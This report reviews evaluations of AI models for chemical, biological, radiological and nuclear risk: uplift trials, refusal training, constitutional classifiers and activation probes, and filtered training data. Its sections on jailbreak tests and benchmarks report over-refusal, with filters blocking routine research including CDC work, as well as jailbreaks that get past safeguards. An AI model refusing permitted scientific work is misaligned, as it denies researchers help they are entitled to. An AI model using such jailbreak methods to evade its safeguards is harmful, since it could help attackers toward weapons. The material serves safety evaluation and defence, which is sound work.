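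Of the 60 people in the model group who had requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis made bench work look like the obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, although many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces.

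If all 60 had reached the bench with the right pieces and the right method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, errors made before the laboratory work began account for a good share of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and that the 2025 models had performed much worse on badly written questions.

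How much protection the remaining part gives is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio separate skills that experts tend to lump together. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided, which counts against it. Models also keep getting better at troubleshooting, the skill that takes people longest to learn.

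### All four kinds of weapon

Few trials have gone beyond biology. Anthropic ran one in 2024 that combined the fields, with 30 experts, and found no significant uplift. The main source is now a July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and at Nemesys Insights, the outside firm Amazon hired to test Nova 2.0 Lite. The study doesn't name the model, but its method and main finding match Amazon's earlier summary of the Nova trial, so it is probably a fuller account of the same exercise. However, Amazon had reported nearly 800 participants, while the study had 527.

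The *threshold exceedance* method requires researchers to decide in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks they will test and how much help is too much. For the chemical, biological and radiological parts, participants had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear part required no minimum coursework. Each participant received a fictional attacker's profile, a target and a budget, and wrote a plan in a six-hour session.

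Some participants planned without the model, some had it from the start, and another group planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This design let Gupta and colleagues measure *generative uplift*, the help a model gives in writing a plan from scratch, separately from *revisionist uplift*, the help it gives in improving an existing plan. A panel of 67 experts in the relevant sciences and in terrorism scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Each plan received four to six assessments.

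Uplift on a measure counted as *material* only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for new and revised plans alike. The researchers also checked whether the model taught at an expert's level and whether the plans looked reliable. They judged reliability by comparing the experts' estimate of a plan's chance of success with the success rate of known past plots.

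| Field | Material uplift | Model's teaching rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Rate in past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

For the nuclear scenario, delivery meant obtaining and smuggling material, since nobody had to plan a detonation.

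The chemical row shows that good answers do not necessarily provide uplift. Experts rated the model's teaching highly in 69% of cases, but the people who received it did not write materially better plans than those with a search engine. Radiological planning was the only field to reach the threshold.

The reliability check is the weakest part of the method. The radiological bar of 7% is based on three successes among 42 known plots, and the plans, at 23%, would have fallen short of the 26% bar used for biology. The check also does not compare the plans with the control group's, so it cannot show how much of the 23% came from the model. The finding of material uplift is stronger evidence because it uses that comparison.

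A "No" in the table also needs careful interpretation. Each group had between 35 and 49 people, and the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, both of which lower the chance of detecting a moderate effect. The rule that uplift must appear in both new and revised plans is also strict, because an attacker who starts from nothing needs help only with a new plan. In the chemical field, the model improved the practical side of existing plans, but this did not count as material uplift. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all estimates of success are untested expert judgments.

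Before release, Amazon extended its filters and trained the model on examples that targeted the kinds of help the trial had exposed. A retest with the same method put the model below the thresholds, although the researchers published no retest scores. In this case a documented assessment led directly to technical safeguards, because the engineers learned from the trial which subject to work on.

### People who already know some biology

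Most of these trials recruited novices because company thresholds are largely about novices. People with training are more likely to notice wrong advice and ask useful follow-up questions. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, PhD-level biologists wrote plans that scored 0.64 out of 1 on average with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

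No public trial appears to have tested experienced people in the laboratory. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), thinks such studies are feasible and pilots should start now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to do something new, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer supervision. For now, assessments of how much a model would help a trained attacker have to rely on written plans and expert opinion.

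### How long an assessment stays valid

The Active Site trial took four people working full time for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. RAND's first trial is even more out of date because it tested models from summer 2023, but NIST's current profile still draws on it.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how fast such results go out of date by repeating 50 widely cited language-model experiments on 20 newer models. Of the original findings, 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings that disappeared were of failures, such as inventing references, that newer models no longer make. None of the 50 experiments was a weapons trial, but "the model did not help novices" is also a finding of failure, and the review of the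 Active Site transcripts suggests that it is going out of date in the same way.

A company should be able to rely on a finding that a model helps people for longer than on a finding that it does not, because later models seldom lose an ability, though new safeguards may block access to it.

A METR publication proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks for each model released in between. Six months also seems about right as the limit on how long a reassuring result for a hosted model remains valid, though a major new model should end it sooner. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the interval to the organisation, and a year would be too long here. Even an unchanged model can become more useful as people learn to use it and outsiders build tools on top of it. Between trials, a company could, at very little cost, test each new model on the trial questions that earlier models got wrong.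 If the new model answers them correctly, the old result no longer applies.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to more trials. According to a METR publication, the obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. That could pay for dozens of trials on Active Site's scale.

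The six-month schedule works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after a trial shows that the model gives dangerous help. A developer that has published its model for download cannot do this for downloaded copies, so its assessment must remain valid for as long as anyone keeps one.

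## Tests of refusal training and filters on hosted models

When a trial shows that a hosted model gives dangerous help, its developer can train the model to refuse or add filters. Published tests suggest that the best refusal training and filters make misuse much harder, that protection varies greatly between companies, and that the strictest filters block many ordinary scientific requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

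Before safety training, a language model will usually answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. Developers teach it to refuse in two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they show the model many requests paired with good responses, such as a polite refusal to help with a nerve agent, and adjust its parameters until it responds similarly. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a separate *reward model* scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Traditional refusal training bases the score on whether the model refused when it should have.

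*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra step that OpenAI uses for models that reason in text before answering. In the first stage, the company attaches its safety policy to each request and has a model reason about the policy before responding. It then discards the unsafe answers and trains on the rest with the policy removed, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

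In refusal training, a model learns from examples rather than a list of forbidden facts, so it must generalise to requests it has never seen. It may learn to judge a request by how dangerous it sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks. The model refused the one that sounded more like a plan for harm and answered the other in full.

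Safety training also generalises less reliably than a model's abilities do. A model trained on enough biology may be able to write a protein sequence even if its safety training contained only ordinary prose. Researchers call this failure *mismatched generalisation*.

### Partial answers

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under *safe completion*, the reward depends on what the answer contains, whatever the user seems to intend. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers safer alternatives. One reward model scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and training uses the product:

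reward = helpfulness × safety

The first section described a user who asks why a virus culture keeps failing. If the virus is dangerous, the possible replies compare as follows, with illustrative scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diagnosis and fix | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Fairly specific advice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation and a suggestion to consult a biosafety officer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
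| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores best, and the model does not have to work out whether the user is a technician or an attacker. Under refusal training, either the exact fix or a bare refusal would have scored best, depending on how the request looked. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and troubleshooting counts towards that.

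Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one, and its safe answers were about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. They then compared GPT-5 with o3. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer, graders rated the harm as moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3. This difference cannot be attributed to the new training alone, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

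A language model did that grading, but OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The reviewers were experienced in general office work and used their own judgement. They could recognise an alarming answer, but they probably could not tell whether a cautious-looking summary contained enough information for a trained microbiologist to misuse.

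OpenAI has kept the approach and reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Thirty-two models and 631 requests

Few companies have published this much about their training, so outsiders have to judge it from what the models do. In the broadest test on biology, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (August 2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues sent 631 requests to each of 32 models. Every request asked for the design of a toxic protein with a particular biological effect, based on known toxins from animals and bacteria.

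The researchers counted refusals, then put the remaining answers through two computer checks. One estimated whether the answer contained a plausible protein, and the other predicted whether that protein would be toxic. The model's *functional harmfulness rate* is the share of all requests that produced an answer passing both checks.

Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Twenty of the 32 models refused fewer than 5% of the requests, including ten that refused none, and five refused more than 90%. The table shows a selection of the models.

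| Model | Requests refused | Functional harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 24.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0% | 0% |

All five models that refused more than 90% of requests had a harmfulness rate of about 1% or less. Among the rest, a higher refusal rate did not mean a lower harmfulness rate. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet their harmfulness rates were almost the same because GPT-5.2 produced more plausible proteins when it did answer. Ministral 3 8B also refused nothing, but it had a harmfulness rate of zero because it could hardly write a protein. A more capable successor with the same training would not have that limitation.

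The refusal rate of a developer's earlier models also doesn't reliably predict that of its later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3% of the requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 5.2%, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 100%. OpenAI's refusal rate fell between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Anyone relying on a model's refusals therefore has to test them again with each release.

Quan and colleagues think the all-or-nothing pattern means that models refuse reliably only when developers train them explicitly on biosecurity. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which refused 2.7% of requests, fits this explanation. In one published example, the model reasoned about whether the request was safe, wrongly concluded that it was, and complied.

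The harmfulness rate overstates the danger in one respect. Nobody made any of the proteins, and the toxicity check uses only their overall chemical composition, so passing it does not mean that a protein would fold, work or be toxic. Scientists also study venom toxins to develop medicines, so a perfect model might not refuse all 631 requests. But the wide spread in refusals does not depend on the computer checks.

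General-purpose safety filters helped little in this test, and the best language model used to judge the answers caught only 17.5% of those that had passed every check. A small classifier that Quan and colleagues trained for the task reduced the harmfulness rate to 0.5% or less on all 32 models. This result is for the benchmark's own requests, and a determined attacker would adapt. Still, a filter built for one subject can evidently protect a model that was never trained to refuse.

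### Classifiers that learn from written rules

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are the best-documented filters of this kind. They are based on a *constitution*, a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A language model uses the rules to write many synthetic conversations, some harmless and some harmful, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. The company can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

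The 2025 version had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one that checked the model's answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off. Each scored how likely the text was to be forbidden, and the system blocked anything above a set threshold.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attempts that would have got past the model's own training. They also made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and use 23.7% more computing power. Outsiders whom the company paid to try to break the system found one universal jailbreak.

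In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, a language model determines whether an attack succeeded by comparing the answer with a list of topics that a full answer should cover. It also grades the answer's technical depth and whether it offers concrete steps. This is a sensible way to grade thousands of attempts, but nobody tests the advice in a laboratory, so a confident answer with a mistake that makes it unworkable could count as a successful attack.

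### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. Some answers looked harmless unless they were read together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps.

The company first replaced the two separate checks with an *exchange classifier*, which assesses the answer in the context of the whole conversation. Attacks succeeded less often, but the classifier cost 50% more to run than the previous system.

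Anthropic then split the work into two stages to reduce costs. A small, inexpensive classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. The first stage can flag conversations on weaker evidence because it only passes them to the second stage and doesn't refuse any itself.

The last step was to replace the cheap classifier with a *probe*, which uses calculations the model has already made. As a model writes each *token* (a word or part of a word), it produces thousands of internal numbers called *activations*. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

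p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a detection. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

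In the finished system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score for those conversations weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two together did better than either alone because they made different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers missed more of the same cases.

The table compares the four designs. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about CBRN weapons.

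| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is good evidence that the final system costs about one-fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. It adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a large model, so expense is no longer a good reason for a developer to go without a filter.

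The final design's refusal rate, measured on a month of real traffic, was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of the older design as rebuilt and retuned for these tests. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop because it compares it with the 0.38% of the original 2025 system. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but thin. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it had been no better than the older design, they would have found 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average in their 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they were not. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds.

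No tester found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The paid testers had also found no such attack on the two-stage design, but experts working outside the reward programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Getting past a filter can also leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science using two of the attacks that had worked on the older design. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who needs expert troubleshooting would lose much of the model's usefulness, though the gap between the two scores suggests that some attacks will degrade the model less than others.

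### The nuclear classifier

Such rules are especially hard for a company to write for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge about which questions are dangerous is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two had been testing Claude together for more than a year when they announced a classifier in August 2025.

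The NNSA supplied a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be heading towards weapons. The developers tested the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts, which they used to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier had sorted the prompts correctly.

The classifier sorted 96% of prompts correctly in preliminary tests. On 300 prompts that would be about 12 mistakes, but the figure does not show how many were dangerous conversations it missed and how many were innocent ones it flagged. That balance matters a great deal with real users, since nearly everyone who asks about reactors is harmless. The 96% also measures how well the classifier sorts plain prompts, not how well it holds up against someone trying to fool it.

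Anthropic runs the classifier on Claude's traffic as part of its system for identifying misuse, and said early data suggested that it worked well on real conversations. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The most useful part to copy is the division of labour, in which the government described the danger without publishing the description and the company turned it into software.

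### How long it takes an expert to break in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The newer model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort to break.

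In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours in cases where those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, so developers have clearly concentrated their defences there. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted. Davies concludes that safety gains come from engineering work and not automatically from smarter models.

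Seven hours of a specialist's time would stop most casual users, but it is much less of an obstacle to an organised group that would also have to spend weeks on laboratory work. AISI also warns that its tests measure whether the model complies, not whether the information is accurate or a novice could use it.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer figure for biological safeguards on hosted models, but two later results suggest that the problem persists. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reported that AISI also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. That test did not cover weapons.

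In July 2026, FAR.AI, a California nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding one that works. The harmful requests covered two subjects, CBRN weapons and explosives, and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one that works would cost more than $14,000. Its estimates were $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

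The automated search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. When experts guided it, it found 385 and 231, according to the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The dollar figures therefore make the weaker models look more secure than they are. They also leave out the work of building the toolkit, which an attacker would have to build or find elsewhere.

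These prices are more informative about the safeguards than the companies' documents are. Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice and set itself a CBRN threshold, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break. Google may have judged that the model had not reached the threshold, in which case its framework would have required less protection. Either way, a customer would not have learned from the framework that another company's model was at least 50 times as expensive to attack.

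The gap also limits what the careful companies can achieve, because someone whom Claude turns away can try Grok within minutes. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole field depends on the least secure capable model available, and that other developers already use known defences against every weakness it found. Both points make a strong case for a common minimum standard.

### What the filters cost scientists

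The average refusal rate is 0.05%, but the rate is much higher among scientists who ask about pathogens. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents refused multi-step research tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies and wrote 46 fictional ones in which a biological hazard became apparent only after the agent analysed the attached data. They ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often.

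Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had considered the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined only 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters were mostly reacting to alarming vocabulary. When they asked the models to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok identified slightly more hazards, 14.5–19.6% compared with 13%. The filters had already blocked so many runs that few were left to measure.

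The test was deliberately hard for filters, because its routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen" and its hazardous tasks avoided them. Real attackers will not always avoid such words. Still, the result matters in practice to scientists, because one refusal can stop an agent's whole chain of work.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording more closely by writing 47 protein-design tasks and giving each one three targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. They ran each of the 141 prompts five times on 19 models. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

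A high refusal rate can mean that a model is careful or that it refuses everything. To distinguish these, the researchers used *Youden's J*, the share of high-risk prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses 90% of high-risk prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8, while one that refuses 95% of both scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at refusing high-risk prompts.

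The high-risk prompts were also framed as legitimate research, so a model improves its J by refusing medical research on dangerous toxins. One prompt, for example, asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how a scientist might begin work on a treatment. The 15 separate prompts with no legitimate framing are a better test of whether a model recognises danger. Seven models refused these every time, and three (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2) refused only one attempt in 75.

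Grok 4.20 was among the seven. Two months later, FAR.AI found that its successor, Grok 4.5, was the cheapest of four models to jailbreak. The versions differ, but the contrast makes sense because a model can recognise an openly dangerous request and still give way to a determined attacker. Developers therefore need both refusal benchmarks and jailbreak tests.

Wintermute's and Weidener's teams work largely at companies that probably stand to gain from fewer refusals, but there is also evidence from elsewhere that refusals hinder legitimate work. The Next Web, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It introduced narrower rules two months later, which suggests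 that much of the original strictness had added little safety.

Providers can refuse fewer legitimate requests by exempting vetted scientists, or by having the filter escalate doubtful requests for closer analysis, as the two-stage design does, instead of refusing them outright. A blanket block can still be reasonable for a short time after the release of a much stronger model, while the developer learns which requests to block. It is harder to justify once the developer has data on whom it is turning away.

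### Tests by the developer and tests by others

Only the developer can make some of these measurements. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could have run a classifier over a month of Claude's traffic. But the developer also chooses the questions, the pass mark and the testing budget, and each choice affects the result.

An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it worked on at least six of Anthropic's eight questions. This threshold is a good way to find attacks that would help someone from start to finish. But an attacker who already has most of the skills may be stuck on a single step, and an attack that answered only the question about that step would not count.

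Safeguards look weaker when any successful attack counts. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 models from five developers on questions about biological weapons, and its attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time depending on the model, according to The Next Web. Its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages. These results are consistent with Anthropic's, because getting some information about biological weapons is much easier than getting a long series of detailed answers. Quoting either company's figures without saying what counted as a success is therefore misleading.

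Government testers can avoid some of the developer's bias and still see inside the system. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal misuse policy and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off certain defences so that AISI could attack the others separately. An outside attacker would have none of this, and so might need more time than AISI did to get past the safeguards. AISI's testers also did not risk losing their accounts, which would slow a real attacker down.

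The outside testers are not entirely separate from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for testing versions of Anthropic's classifiers. That testing probably helped Claude become one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. This is no reason to doubt the ranking, but a developer whose safeguards FAR.AI had never tested was at a disadvantage.

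Outside testers do not always get the version that customers use. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Red-teaming a properly configured system would have missed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A published result should therefore name the exact configuration tested, and someone should repeat a sample of the attacks on the live service after release.

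## Experiments on downloadable models and filtered training data

A company that hosts its model can act on a bad test result by retraining a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had no way to recall those copies.

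The developer of a downloaded model has no accounts to check or conversations to review, so its only controls are the licence terms and whatever it did to the model before release.

### What a licence can do

Many open-weight models come with terms that forbid weapons work. These have some force against established organisations. A drug company that builds a product on the model, for example, will probably read them, because it could lose the right to use the model if it broke the terms. The developer can also cite the terms when it sues a user or asks a website to take down a modified copy, but it first has to find out about the use, identify the user and reach a court with authority over them. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

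Meta's experience with Llama shows how little the developer can do when a user ignores the terms. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, and the company called this one unauthorised, but it had no account to close and could not take the model back. Reuters could report the project because the researchers had described it in a published paper. People planning an attack would not publish their work.

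### What the model can do without its safeguards

A 2026 RAND study found that the safeguards on open-weight models were cheap to remove and that the models' capabilities were close to those of frontier models. A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. The refusal rate still matters for casual users and for companies that host the model unchanged, but it does not limit what a determined person can get from it.

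The AI company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open-weight models. On 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam highest. A score of 31% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, the best of the models scored 56.4% and experts scored 21.1%. The trials with novices showed that people get less out of a model than its test scores suggest, but the knowledge is available to anyone who can elicit it.

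*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model for which it activated ASL-3, in May 2025. On that estimate, downloadable models of similar ability, which nobody can filter in a lasting way, would have arrived by about May 2026.

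To estimate the worst case before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. The margin was small on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, at 1.2 percentage points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

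This is the right kind of test for an open-weight model, because it assumes that the safeguards will fail. Its weakness is that OpenAI could retrain the model only with 2025 methods, while the weights will remain available to people who later have better methods. Few other developers do anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

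### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

The reasoning behind training-data filtering, which NIST suggests in one of its 31 CBRN actions, is that removing a model's refusals doesn't help an attacker if the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test. It comes mainly from researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and AISI.

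The team first used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then searched every training document for those terms with a simple program. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set. For the rest, the team trained a classifier on about 198,000 examples to separate documents about hazardous subjects from those that merely used the same words. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

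The team then removed the flagged documents and trained language models from scratch on what was left. To err on the side of removing too much, they skipped the classifier for the main phase of training and dropped every document the word search had caught, 8.4% of the total. In one version, they used the classifier for the short final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the same number as an unfiltered comparison model.

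The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, which Amazon also uses. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore kept only the questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format. On ordinary multiple choice they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model.

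The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, and school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the test of harmless biology because those subjects overlap with the removed material. The scores therefore do not measure the loss of knowledge in those subjects, which a vaccine maker would probably notice.

### Teaching the model what it missed

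Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Training proceeds in *steps*, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly after a batch of text. Earlier protections usually failed within a few hundred steps, while the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles also didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other protections.

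The researchers doubt that 10,000 steps is much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect that getting good text to train on would be harder. The public collection of weapons-related questions and documents they used cost its makers over $200,000, and it is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take more expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such text an attacker would need.

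Another open question, listed by Casper and colleagues, is whether larger models need stricter filters. Beam has about 73 times as many parameters as the filtered models and was trained on about 43 times as much text. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of the training text is hazardous and that a filter misses 5% of it. A model trained on 550 billion tokens would be exposed to about 27 million hazardous ones. A model trained on Beam's 23.8 trillion would be exposed to about 1.2 billion, roughly four times as many as the researchers used in their attack. The hazardous text would be mixed with far more other text, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

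### Why other filters achieved less

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) covered all four kinds of weapon and compared six ways of identifying hazardous text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions sorted sample documents most accurately, but it was too expensive to run over a whole training set. A much smaller classifier did nearly as well, so the researchers used that. When they also had Claude check the documents the classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their sample documents, which language models had written, were not realistic enough.

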